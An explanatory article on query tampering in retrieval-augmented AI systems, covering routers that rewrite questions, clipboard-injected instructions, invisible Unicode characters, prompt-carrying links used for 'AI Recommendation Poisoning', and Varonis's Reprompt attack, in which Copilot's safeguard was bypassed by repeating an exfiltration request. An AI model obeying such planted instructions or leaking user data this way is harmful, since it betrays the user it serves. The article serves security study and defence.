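# Tampering with a user's query before an AI system retrieves documents for it

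## How a question travels through a retrieval system

A system that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by first fetching relevant passages from a collection of documents, the corpus, and then giving them to a language model along with the question. Company help desks, university course assistants and chatbots with web search all work roughly like this. The practical reason, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), is that a model's knowledge is fixed when its training ends, so it cannot answer from a client's files or yesterday's news unless someone supplies them.

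Much of the security research on RAG concerns the corpus, where an attacker may be able to plant documents. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats by three components: the corpus, the retriever that searches it, and the generator, which is the model that writes the answer. The user's question is not one of the three, although some of the attacks the paper covers depend on a trigger phrase in the question. Someone can also change the question before the search starts. The query channel is every step the question passes through before the system searches with it. Query tampering is a change to the question in this channel, made by someone other than the user or by text the user did not knowingly endorse, that alters what the user asked for.

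Suppose an employee opens her company's HR assistant and types: "How many days of parental leave do I get?"

### From the keyboard to the application server

The question starts as text in a text box, stored unencrypted in the browser's memory. The page's scripts can read and change it there, and so can a browser extension with permission for that site. When the user presses Enter, the page puts the text in a request, usually with a session identifier and perhaps the earlier conversation, and the browser sends it towards the application server, the program that runs the assistant.

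The browser encrypts the request with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind the "https" in a web address. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current text of the standard, specifies that the server proves its identity, only the endpoints can see the data, and nobody can modify the data in transit without detection. These properties should hold even if an attacker controls the entire network between the endpoints, so a stranger on the same café Wi-Fi can't read the question or change it undetected.

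The TLS standard defines an "endpoint" as the client or the server of one connection. TLS does not require that server to be the program that will answer the question. It may be an intermediary, meaning any proxy, router, gateway or middleware that receives a message and passes it on.

O'Reilly's *Architectural Components of the Web* describes a tunnel as an intermediary that relays raw data between two connections without inspecting it, and encrypted traffic can pass through one intact. Other intermediaries terminate TLS, acting as the server for the user's connection and as the client for a second connection further on. If the HR assistant sits behind a gateway that does this, the browser encrypts the question with keys it shares with the gateway. The gateway decrypts the question, decides where to send it, and encrypts it again with different keys, shared with the application server. If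 "parental leave" were changed to "sick leave" between decryption and re-encryption, both connections would still pass every integrity check, because each check covers only the bytes sent between the two endpoints of one connection.

It is normal for an intermediary to hold plain text. In early web definitions, reproduced in *Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia*, a proxy would "interpret and, if necessary, rewrite a request message" before forwarding it, and a client might not know it was talking to a gateway. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the same arrangement in today's API routers, which put models from several providers behind a single address. The router ends the client's TLS session and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds the whole exchange in plain text until the request ends. The researchers call this the intended behaviour of a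 terminating reverse proxy.

A check that spans the entire route could catch a change, for instance a signature that the user's device puts on the question and the receiving end verifies. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, report that no model provider enforces such cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. Their attack classes, which Xie and colleagues adopt, cover routers that insert malicious code into the traffic or steal secrets from it. So these papers do more to establish that a router can rewrite a question than to document anyone using one that way. Still, Xie and colleagues' definition of a faithful relay counts a request altered before it reaches the provider as a failure, just like an altered reply.

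The application server is a TLS endpoint, so it holds the question in plain text. If it calls an outside service to process the text, or a model provider to write the answer, each call is a new connection, and the text sent over it is again readable at both ends.

### The text that the search uses

The application server identifies the employee by her session and prepares a search. The text it searches with is called the retrieval key, and it may differ from what she typed.

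*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026), an evaluation of a course assistant, shows both cases. The assistant searched with a student's first question unchanged. For each later message, it used the conversation so far to write a self-contained query, because a follow-up often means little on its own. In the HR example, "And if we adopt?" would become something like "How many days of leave does an employee get after adopting a child?" The assistant used the rewritten query only for the search and passed the student's original message to the model that wrote the answer.

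Rewriting can do much more than fill in a missing subject. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists splitting a complex question into parts, adding related terms, and generating a hypothetical answer to search with. The last technique, called HyDE, is based on the idea that a document looks more like an answer than like a question. For the leave question, a model might invent the sentence "Employees may take 16 weeks of parental leave after the birth of a child." The search can still work if the figure is wrong, as long as the sentence resembles the real policy.

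With a rewriter in place the question splits into two copies. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (2025) sets this out formally: a rewriter turns the user's question q into one or more search queries, the retriever fetches documents with those queries, and the answering model receives the original q together with the documents. A change made before the split reaches both copies. A change made at the rewriter reaches only the search, and the model then reads the true question next to passages fetched for a different one. (Systems differ here, and an application could just as well pass the rewritten text to the model.)

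Honest rewriting makes tampering harder to spot, because the typed question and the retrieval key normally differ. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of which brands AI search recommends, reports cases in which ChatGPT turned a single request into several searches with a different mix of intents from the original. Tang and colleagues point out that a rewriting step has no way to detect its own errors, so the system still returns an answer, but a weaker one with no trace of where the loss occurred. Finding the loss would require running a second search without the rewrite, at added expense.

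In agentic RAG, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. It may read the leave policy, find a reference to a separate rule for part-time staff, and write a new query to look up that rule. The first retrieval key comes from the user's message, but later ones also depend on what the model has just read.

### Embeddings, similarity and top-k

The system now has to match the retrieval key against the corpus. It has already cut the company's documents into passages and computed an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. At question time, the system computes an embedding of the retrieval key in the same way.

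A similarity score says how close two embeddings are. A common choice is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this invented example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. The question is (3, 4), the parental leave policy is (4, 3), the sick leave policy is (0, 5) and the parking rules are (4, −3). All four arrows have length 5, so the parental leave policy scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, the sick leave policy 20/25 = 0.80, and the parking rules (12 − 12)/25 = 0.

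The retriever sorts the passages by score and keeps the k highest-ranked ones, called the top-k. With k = 2, it keeps the parental and sick leave policies and drops the parking rules. The course assistant used k = 7. In its basic form, top-k retrieval has no minimum score, so it returns k passages even when none of them is relevant.

Not every system relies on embeddings alone. BM25, an older method that Tang and colleagues still rate as a strong baseline that needs little compute, matches exact terms. This helps with names and identifiers but fails when a question and a passage use different words for the same thing. Hybrid systems run both methods and merge the rankings, and some also rerank the candidates before passing any to the model. The first-stage scores from either method measure how well a passage matches the retrieval key, not whether the key is still the employee's question.

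### Prompt assembly, roles and prompt injection

The application next builds the prompt, the full text that the model will read. Tran and colleagues write the last step as

y = F(q, R, P)

where y is the answer, F the model, q the question, R the retrieved passages and P the developer's instructions. By default an application simply joins these pieces into one long input.

Chat models take that input as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions ("Answer only from company policy"), the user role holds the person's question, and the tool role holds what other software returned, such as search results. Model developers generally train models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool output. Applications differ in which role they use for retrieved passages, and some paste them into the user message beside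 the question.

A role is a label that the application attaches to a text based on the slot it arrived through, regardless of who wrote it. Anything that reaches the application server in the question field gets the user role, including words that an extension or a gateway added.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the text comes in the user's message, such as a command to ignore the developer's rules, and indirect if it comes in content the model reads, such as a retrieved document or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect kind in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's chatbot, among other systems. They argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions: a policy document and a command both reach the model as text, and training makes the model tend to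 tell them apart but doesn't guarantee that it will.

Pasted text doesn't fit neatly into the division between direct and indirect injection. Greshake and colleagues describe a delivery method in which a user copies a snippet containing a hidden prompt from an attacker's website and pastes it into ChatGPT. The prompt arrives through the user's input, as in direct injection, but the user is the victim and someone else wrote the prompt. Query tampering also need not involve injection, since a tampered query can be an ordinary question, such as "How many days of sick leave do I get?", with no other instruction to the model.

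The model then writes its answer, often with a citation for each claim, and the application sends it back through the same chain of connections. The employee can use a citation to check the answer against a passage, but the citation doesn't show whether the system retrieved that passage for the question she asked.

### Where the question travels on trust

Several of these steps include checks. The table lists what an ordinary system verifies at each step and what its designers assume. Individual products may add more checks.

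| Step | What the text counts as, by convention | What a check covers | What no check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser text box | The user's own words | Length and format, at most | Whether the user wrote or even read all of it |
| One TLS connection | The message as sent | The server's identity and the bytes between two endpoints | Changes before or after that connection |
| Intermediary that terminates TLS | The message, passed on faithfully | Often the caller's credentials | Whether the outgoing text equals the incoming text |
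| Application server | A question from the account holder | The login or session | Whether the account holder chose these words |
| Rewriter | The same question in better wording | Usually nothing | Whether the meaning survived |
| Embedding and search | The right thing to look for | Closeness of passage and retrieval key | Closeness of retrieval key and original question |
| Prompt and model | A request with the user's authority | Role labels, and in some products a filter for suspicious instructions | Who wrote the text under the label |

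The login establishes that the request belongs to the employee's account. The system then treats every word in the request as authorized by her and gives the request access to any document she may open. This shortcut is reasonable as long as the person who holds the account also controls the text.

She can't easily spot the change on her screen either. A chat window typically displays the question as the browser recorded it, so if a gateway later changes "parental" to "sick", she still sees her original wording. The answer gives a number of days correctly copied from a genuine company document, and the only visible clue may be the policy title in the citation.

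## What counts as tampering with a query

Let q be the question as the user meant to send it. Tampering replaces it with

q' = T(q)

where T is whatever the attacker does to the text. T can add a sentence at the end, swap a single word, or discard the question and put another in its place. Because tampering has to alter what the user asked for, correcting "parentel leave" to "parental leave" doesn't count: the text changes but the request does not.

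A change to a query can be tampering even if the answer is still correct. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *Injecting Falsehoods*. They study an attacker who intercepts questions on the way to a model, and they formally count a change as an attack only if the model then answers incorrectly. That suits an experiment, where the researchers know the right answer and can count failures, but it fits the HR assistant less well. If someone changes "parental leave" to "sick leave" and the company happens to grant the same number of days for both, the employee gets the right number from the wrong policy. If the company raises one of the two a year later, the same change gives her the wrong number. It makes little sense to say that the tampering began in the second year.

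### Changed questions, changed answers and eavesdropping

Derner, Batistič and colleagues (2024) give prompt tampering its own category in *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models*, first posted in 2023. They sort attacks by target (the user, the model or a third party) and by whether they damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the exchange. Attacks on the user take place on the path between the user and the model. An attacker can change the prompt before it reaches the model (prompt tampering) or the reply before it reaches the user (response tampering), both of which damage integrity. Eavesdropping, in which the attacker reads the exchange without changing it, damages confidentiality.

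Derner and colleagues give an example of prompt tampering in which a lawyer asks for relevant precedents and an attacker changes the request to one for fictional cases. They also describe "prompt bloating", in which the attacker adds requests that make the model bury its answer in a very long text. They class bloating separately because it damages availability, but it is also query tampering under the definition used here, since the user didn't ask for the extra material.

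Derner and colleagues demonstrate prompt tampering by putting an instruction to answer wrongly in front of "What is the capital of Spain?", and ChatGPT replies "Lisbon". Judged by its wording alone, the instruction is a prompt injection, which the taxonomy lists separately, among attacks on the model. The example counts as tampering because someone else added the instruction to an ordinary question, and the person harmed is the one who asked it. The classification therefore depends on who added the instruction and whom it was used against.

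The taxonomy is dated in one respect, because it assumes that the attacker gains unauthorized access to the path or lures the user to a fraudulent service. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, study agents whose users deliberately send their traffic through a relay, often to save money or get around regional restrictions. These users authorize the relay to read their messages but not to alter what the agent executes. Both require the same technical access, so the relay can make alterations without breaking in.

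The taxonomy also has no retrieval step. Surveys of RAG security do, but they cover query tampering only briefly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sorted 64 attack papers by where the attacker first acts. In 42 of them the attacker poisons the corpus, and in five the attacker manipulates retrieval itself. According to the survey, the attack alters the query in three of those five papers and corrupts the retriever in the other two. The survey leaves out attacks that stay within the user's prompt and never involve outside knowledge, so this is not a count of all research on changed questions.

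### What the attacker can read, write and see

Attackers differ in whether they can read a question, change it, or both. An eavesdropper only reads it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, assume an attacker who appends the same short suffix to every question without knowing its content. Such an attacker can't swap "parental" for "sick", because he doesn't know that the word is there. Fastowski and colleagues tested one attack that appends a fixed instruction and two that first extract the fact behind the question, which requires reading it.

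Appending text to a query leaves the original words in place, so the retrieval key still partly resembles the real question and the model may still answer it. Rewriting the query avoids this but makes the tampering easier to notice, because an employee who asks about leave and reads about parking will suspect something. Fastowski and colleagues chose to add text for roughly this reason, since the reply stays consistent in style and content and the user is less likely to detect the interference.

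Tampering also varies in how many queries it affects. If an attacker changes every request, a tester can catch him with a few questions whose results she knows in advance. If he changes only requests that contain a particular word or come from a particular account, she may never see a change. Liu and colleagues call this conditional delivery. They define it for routers that alter replies, but the idea applies equally well to questions. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test 20 services that relay requests to models. They likewise assume that a relay may behave differently depending on the account, the prompt or whether it detects a test. Pasted text has a much narrower scope than a change to every request. It affects the message into which the user pastes it, and perhaps later ones if the application builds its searches from the conversation so far.

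An attacker who sees the answers can learn secrets from them and find out whether T worked, while one who doesn't see them has to choose T in advance without knowing whether it will work.

The last difference is whether the user could notice. Pasted text sits in the text box, where she could in principle read it, but a change at a gateway happens out of her view. Wu and colleagues note that customers of a relay can inspect its responses and their account records but usually not what the relay sends onward. They did find one indirect sign, which is that five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments by which providers measure text) than the official service for identical requests. These counts alone don't show whether a relay added that much text to the prompt or inflated the count.

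Some researchers doubt that attackers can often alter users' questions. *MIRAGE* (2025), which presents a way to poison a corpus without knowing the users' questions, dismisses rival attacks that need a trigger phrase in the query because this requirement is "rarely feasible in realistic, open-domain settings". This objection is reasonable for an attacker who controls nothing between the user and the AI system, but much weaker for one who controls a relay the user has configured or a company gateway that every question passes through.

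### Before retrieval or after it

In the formula y = F(q, R, P), the passages R depend on the question. Writing R(q) for the passages that the retriever returns for q makes this visible. An untouched request gives

y = F(q, R(q), P)

A change between the user and the application reaches both the search and the model:

y = F(q', R(q'), P)

A change between the application and the model comes too late for the search:

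y = F(q', R(q), P)

In the earlier example with k = 2, the retriever returned the parental and sick leave policies for the question about parental leave, but not the parking rules. If an attacker changes the question to "Where may I park?" before retrieval, the retriever fetches the parking rules and the model answers from them. If the attacker makes the change after retrieval, the model receives the parking question with the two leave policies, and it either says that it can't find the answer or makes one up. Changing "parental leave" to "sick leave" would work at either point, but after retrieval only because the sick leave policy happened to be among the retrieved passages.

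Many model routers sit at the later point. The routers and relays that Xie and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues study all stand between a client program and a model provider. When the HR assistant's server runs its own search and then calls a model through one of them, the search finishes before the router receives anything. A relay is easy to put in this position. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a popular routing service, and found 25 to which a custom model address could apply. Of those, 23 let users supply their own credentials or such an address. This figure counts what the programs permit and doesn't measure how many users rely on an untrustworthy relay.

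A change at this point alters only the model's input, but that input contains everything the model will read, including the developer's instructions, the passages and the question. The router's operator could change any of these. He could replace the parental leave policy in the prompt with a forged one without touching the corpus. But he can use only the text that arrives and whatever he invents, because he can't make the company's search fetch a document that the original question would not have fetched.

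| Point of change | The search uses | The model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Between user and application | q' | q' with passages for q' |
| In a rewriter that feeds only the search | q' | q with passages for q' |
| Between application and model, after the application has searched | q | q' with passages for q |
| Between an agent and a model that writes the searches | A key that the model derives from q' | q' with passages for that key |

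### When the model writes its own searches

The last row is an exception to the rule about routers. *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how, in a chatbot with plug-ins, the model processes the question before it calls an outside service for information. Agents that run their own searches work in the same order.

Suppose the HR assistant is such an agent and reaches its model through a router. The agent sends the model the employee's question and a list of tools, one of which searches the company's documents. The model replies with a tool call, a structured instruction to run that search with a particular key, such as "parental leave policy". The router passes the call back to the agent, which runs the search and sends the passages to the model, again through the router. The model then either answers or asks for another search.

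The router is in the same place, but it now comes before retrieval, and its operator can tamper with the query at two points. They can change the question on its way to the model, which then writes a sensible search for sick leave. Or they can change the key in the tool call on its way back, so that the agent looks up a different policy from the one the model requested. Xie and colleagues point out that an agent executes the altered version of a tool call, and that in a coding agent the call carries the developer's own authority. The HR agent would run the altered search with whatever access the employee has.

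Liu et al. and Xie et al. class a changed tool call as response tampering because it travels from the provider to the client. It is also query tampering, because the key inside it is the text the system is about to search with. Classing it as response tampering helps in deciding which messages need a signature, and classing it as query tampering helps in working out which documents the system will fetch.

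An agent commonly resends the whole conversation at each step, including the employee's original message, so the router's operator has to change the question each time. If the operator changes "parental" to "sick" only once, the model's next input will contain the original question about parental leave alongside the model's own search for sick leave, and the model may correct the search. A program can easily repeat the change, but it has to keep track of what it changed.

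The same applies when a provider runs web searches on its own servers, because any change a router makes to the query on its way to the provider happens before the search.

### Hard cases

If the employee herself types an instruction to ignore the access rules and list everyone's salary, that is not query tampering, because it is the question she wanted to ask. It may be a direct prompt injection, and Xu and colleagues have a category for attacks that extract protected documents through questions. A thief who logs in with her password isn't tampering either, because he is impersonating her and she has asked no question for him to change.

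Pasted text is harder to classify. If the employee copies a paragraph about leave from a forum and pastes it below her question, the paragraph may contain a hidden sentence that asks for something else. The part of the definition about someone other than the user doesn't clearly apply, because she did the pasting, but the part about text she did not knowingly endorse does. The sentence still counts as tampering if it was in plain sight and she didn't read that far, since having text on her screen is not the same as endorsing it. But if the paragraph contains only a false claim, say that the law grants 30 weeks, and she asks whether her company complies, nobody has changed her question. She is asking what she means to ask, although someone has deceived her about the law.

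A company gateway may replace people's names with a placeholder before sending a question to an outside service, perhaps without the user's knowledge. Many HR questions keep their meaning without the name. But "Who approved Anna Weber's leave?" no longer identifies whose leave the user is asking about, so this replacement counts as tampering under a literal reading of the definition.

Unlike an attacker, this gateway is authorized to make its changes. In *AEX*, a proposal for signing exchanges with model services, Guan (2026) notes that requests often pass through middleware that adds default settings, rewrites prompts or inserts policy text. He therefore distinguishes unauthorized changes from rewriting that the client has explicitly accepted. In his scheme, a trusted intermediary signs a receipt linking the request it received to the one it passed on. Wu and colleagues also treat format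 conversion as normal service, along with the use of a substitute model that the user has accepted. On this view, the redacting gateway isn't tampering as long as it does what the company and its staff agreed to. That agreement wouldn't cover an operator secretly swapping one employee's name for another's.

A query rewriter can change a question's meaning without anyone intending it. The follow-up "And if we adopt?" might become "What happens if the company adopts a new leave policy?" This goes beyond the rewording the operator authorized, but calling it tampering would make every bad paraphrase an attack. It is better to call it a rewriting error and keep the word "tampering" for deliberate changes. That distinction can be hard to apply, because logs don't record intent and a signed receipt wouldn't establish it. Guan concedes that his scheme can't show that an accepted change to a model's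 output was correct or reasonable, and the same limit seems to apply to a rewritten question.

The attacker's words in the pasted paragraph reach the model as if they were the employee's own. One can call this prompt laundering, meaning passing an attacker's text through a trusted person or component so that it arrives with the user's authority. The phrase is a descriptive label, and no settled use of it turned up in the research discussed here. Prompt laundering overlaps with query tampering but is not the same thing. If a colleague persuades the employee to request a report for him, and she knows what she is requesting, he has laundered his request through her but has not changed any question of hers. A poisoned passage normally involves neither laundering nor query tampering, since it arrives as retrieved material.

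### Why change the question and not the answer?

A gateway that carries a user's questions usually carries the answers too, so its operator could leave the question alone and write a false number of days into the reply. That looks simpler because it doesn't depend on how the retriever and the model react. Luo and colleagues provide a rough measure of the advantage. On ASB, a benchmark of agent tasks, altering one field in the model's reply misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for prompt injection. The gap may be smaller for query tampering, because a discreetly reworded question might work better than an injected command. The underlying reason for the gap still applies, though, since training can help a model resist a bad instruction but not an edit made after it has finished writing.

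Some attackers can alter only the question because they never handle the answer. Examples include someone who writes a poisoned paragraph and someone who controls middleware that processes only requests. This limit doesn't explain why an attacker who controls a two-way gateway, which handles both questions and answers, would alter the question.

A better reason to change the question rather than the answer is that the application can reach things the attacker can't. The operator of a gateway in front of the HR assistant can invent a leave entitlement, but he doesn't know what a confidential reorganization plan says. If he changes the employee's question to one about the plan, the application searches with the employee's permissions, and he reads the result on its way back. If the application also has tools, a changed question might make it file a leave request, which editing the answer would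 not do. Changing the question also helps an attacker who only wants to deceive the employee, because an employee who follows the citation finds a genuine company document, whereas an invented figure would fail that check.

This reason is strong for a gateway between the user and the application but weak for a router between an agent and its model. The replies passing through such a router contain the tool calls, so an operator who alters a reply can run a search or trigger an action without touching the question. Fastowski and colleagues add that a misled model states the falsehood in its own words, which makes it more believable. But Luo and colleagues show that a relay can send an altered reply back to the same model to smooth the wording, so an attacker who changes answers can also make a falsehood read like the model's own writing.

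Fastowski and colleagues also write that company gateways often sign responses but not questions. The signature may be an HMAC, a short tag computed from the message and a secret key. An attacker who alters a response invalidates the tag, but if he alters the question, the server signs the resulting false answer as authentic.

They cite no source for the claim that this is common. At least for model providers, the claim conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that none enforces integrity between client and model. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post that goes through the full text of Liu and colleagues' paper, quotes them as saying they know of no major provider that signs the tool calls it returns. Luo and colleagues also report that providers attach no verifiable integrity tags. *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, a blog post by the vendor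 Airia, mentions a partial exception: Anthropic signs the blocks containing its models' extended thinking, but not ordinary text or tool calls.

The two positions can be reconciled in principle. Fastowski and colleagues are writing about gateways inside companies, and a company can sign what its gateway sends to staff regardless of what the model provider does. The signature would stop someone between the gateway and the user from altering answers, but it would not show that the gateway passed on what the model wrote. Neither side offers evidence that companies do this often, so for the public services that most routers connect to, signed answers don't explain well why anyone would tamper with the query instead of the answer.

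That could change, depending on what providers decide to sign. According to the same blog post, Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's identity, the tool name and arguments, the reason the model stopped, and a one-time value from the client, but not the user's question. A router could then no longer alter a tool call undetected, but its operator could still alter the question and pass along a validly signed reply to the altered version, as Fastowski and colleagues describe. Luo and colleagues avoid this by having the user's side sign outgoing queries as well. Guan's signature covers a digest of the request along with the response, so a client can check whether the reply belongs to the question it sent.

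## Pasted text, prepared links and browser extensions

The kind of signature Guan proposes covers a request as the client sends it. If someone changes the text earlier, while it is still on the user's device, the client signs the changed version and every later check passes. An attacker can interfere at that stage by adding words to a passage that the user copies and pastes, or by giving her a link that already contains a question. He can also use a browser extension she has installed, either one he controls or a legitimate one in which he has found a flaw.

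| Route | What the attacker needs | What the user can see | What the attacker can read | How long it lasts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | A page from which she copies | The added text, unless it is invisible or buried in a long passage | Nothing, unless the added text makes the model leak data | One conversation, or longer if the assistant saves it to memory | Demonstrations |
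| Prepared link | One click while she is logged in | The prompt, in the link's address and usually in the chat | Nothing, unless the prompt makes the model leak data | One conversation, or longer through memory | Real use for promotion; data theft in demonstrations |
| Malicious extension | An installed extension that he controls | Often nothing, though a changed question may show up in her chat history | Questions and answers | Until she removes it | Real extensions that capture prompts; demonstrations of writing them |
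| Flaw in an honest extension | A visit to his web page | Little or nothing | Whatever the assistant can open for her | Until the developer fixes the flaw | Demonstration |

### Pasted text

A web page's scripts can detect when a user copies text and put different text on the clipboard. Some news sites use this to add a line naming the source. In April 2023 the researcher Roman Samoilenko used this technique against ChatGPT. Willison (2023) explained in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* that the page appended instructions to whatever a visitor copied, so that she would paste them into ChatGPT along with the text she wanted. Samoilenko also set up a web tool where people could try this. Tom's Hardware covered the tool in *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* and noted that the method works without any plug-in.

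The attacker needs a page that people copy text from, either his own or one where he can run a script. He doesn't need access to the victim's device or account, but he can't see what she asks, so the text he adds has to work with almost any question. It reaches the model only if she pastes and sends it without reading to the end.

Samoilenko's instructions also let the attacker read part of the conversation. ChatGPT could display images from outside addresses in its replies, and the instructions made the model include a one-pixel image whose address contained data from the chat. When the browser loaded the image, it sent that data to the attacker's server. Willison later added that mitigation had started in December 2023, about eight months after the demonstration. Blocking such images stops the leak, but pasted instructions can still reach the model.

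In Samoilenko's version, the user can see the added text once she pastes it. Pasting also defeats some ways of hiding text on a web page. For example, white letters on a white background turn black in a plain text box.

Invisible characters can survive copying and pasting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that take up no space on the screen. It also includes a set of "tag" characters that correspond to the ordinary alphabet but that most software doesn't display. Someone can put a sentence written in tag characters between two visible words without changing how the text box looks. The sentence has no effect if the application removes these characters before processing the message, and a model that receives them may or may not read them as words.

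Control characters, which originally told a device to do something such as move back one space, are a related case. *Don't you (forget NLP)* (Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues, 2023), a report by members of Dropbox's security team, describes prompt injection with these characters in ChatGPT. A month later, the same researchers published further work on repeated character sequences that make models unstable on questions they are supposed to answer only from supplied content. The HR assistant is also supposed to answer this way, but results from 2023 models are weak evidence of how a current model would react.

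When the employee presses Enter, the browser sends the pasted paragraph and her own question as a single string. According to *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a request from a modified client looks well-formed and authenticated, but the server can't distinguish the user's words from the client's additions unless the client explicitly sends that information. A text box doesn't normally record which words came from the clipboard, so pasted text has the same problem, which makes pasting the simplest form of prompt laundering.

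### OpenAI's rule on quoted text

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives quoted text no authority by default in any message, including the user's. Quoted text includes text in quotation marks, in a structured format such as JSON or XML, or in special blocks for untrusted material. The model should treat instructions inside it as information. Unquoted text in a user message carries the user's authority, and the model should follow it unless a higher-ranking rule forbids that.

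An employee who pastes a forum paragraph below her question will probably not put quotation marks around it. OpenAI says the model should still try to infer where the pasted text begins and ends, and treat it as if the user had quoted it. OpenAI considers this especially important when the user may not have noticed an instruction, for instance in a long and otherwise harmless message, or when following it could do irreversible damage. In those cases, the model should ask before acting if it can.

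In OpenAI's worked example, a user pastes an article with productivity tips and asks for an email summarizing it for her team. The article's postscript contains an instruction to search her email for social security numbers and forward them to an outside address. A model that follows the rule drafts the summary, points out the postscript, and asks whether she wants it carried out or copied it by accident. It sends nothing unless she asks again.

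The postscript is fairly easy to catch because it has nothing to do with the summary. A pasted sentence that fits the request is harder to catch. If the paragraph about leave ends with "Please answer for part-time staff only", the employee could well have written that herself, and there is no way to tell from the text whether she did. The potential damage is also small enough that a model might reasonably not ask her.

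The rule is a target for training and doesn't guarantee how a model behaves. OpenAI states in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the specification a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it. OpenAI has also continued to revise the text, and in December 2025 it announced new principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*.

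The rule also covers only what a model does with the text it reads. It does not affect a retriever that turns the whole message into an embedding, because the retriever processes all text the same way, whatever its authority. If the HR assistant searches with the employee's first message unchanged, as the course assistant described earlier did, the search uses the forum paragraph along with her question. The answering model may then correctly ignore every instruction in the paragraph and still work from passages that the paragraph helped to select. If a model writes the search query, the rule can help at that step, provided the model follows it.

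### Links that arrive with a question inside

Many AI assistants accept a question as part of a web address. The question follows a label such as "q=" in the link, and when the assistant's page loads, it copies the question into the prompt box. People use this for bookmarks and share buttons. Microsoft (2026) lists such link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. A company's own assistant is exposed only if its developers built the same feature. If they did, an email about leave balances could contain a genuine link to the HR assistant with a question chosen by the sender.

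If the page fills in the text but waits for the user to press Enter, she can read the prompt before submitting it. In *Reprompt*, a report by the data security company Varonis, Copilot processed the text from a link as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. The link pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, so the usual advice to check the domain before clicking would not have helped her.

There is good evidence that companies use prepared links on real people. Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences that some assistants keep from one conversation to the next. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one of the companies sold security products. All 31 were real businesses rather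 than hackers or scammers. Microsoft calls the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

A typical link sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, though some links arrived by email. Clicking the link opened the reader's assistant with a prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included complete marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a software package that supplies the buttons. It also found vendors promoting such tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

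This is query tampering in the sense used here, because the reader who clicks the button asks for a summary and the company adds a request that she didn't make and probably didn't read. She could have found the request by hovering over the button, which shows the full address, or by reading the prompt box, where the text appears in Microsoft's example. But a long address in the corner of a browser window is easy to overlook.

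The effect can outlast the tampered question. If the assistant saves the instruction, it will treat the company as a source the user prefers when she asks about something else weeks later. Nobody changes that later question, but the model reads the saved preference along with it. If the assistant writes its own searches, the preference could also influence what it looks up. The user can undo this by deleting the entry from her saved memories, if she thinks to look there. Microsoft adds that many of these websites have comment sections, so an assistant that trusts the whole site may give a stranger's comment too much weight.

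Microsoft counted attempts. Its figures don't include how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many recommendations changed. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot. The companies that planted the links receive nothing back from the reader's conversation, so they have to guess at the effect or test the links on their own accounts.

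Microsoft's protections include filters for known injection patterns, separation of user instructions from outside content, and controls for viewing and removing memories. The company also published searches that administrators can use to find AI assistant links that contain words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite". These searches are well suited to the promotional links, but they would miss a link that asks the HR assistant a misleading question about leave, since it needs none of those words.

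### Reprompt and the theft of answers

The promotional links send nothing back to the sender, but Varonis showed that a link can make an assistant send user data to an attacker. In its Reprompt demonstration, the link contained instructions for Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers, to fetch an address on the attacker's server and include information about the user in that address. Copilot's safeguard removed sensitive data only from the first such request, so the instructions included doing everything twice. In one test, Copilot removed a secret phrase on the first attempt and sent it on the second.

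The server then replied with a new instruction, Copilot carried it out and reported back, and the server sent the next one, which could build on the previous answer. Varonis used this exchange to obtain the user's name, location, local time and a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued after the user closed the Copilot tab because the login session stayed valid. The link contained only the opening instruction, so no one could tell from it what the attacker was after.

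Reprompt begins as text in the user's message and continues as indirect prompt injection from the attacker's server. It fits the definition of query tampering only loosely, because a person who clicks on a Reprompt link may not have asked anything, in which case the attacker forges a question instead of changing one. The application can't distinguish the two cases and answers with the user's access rights in both.

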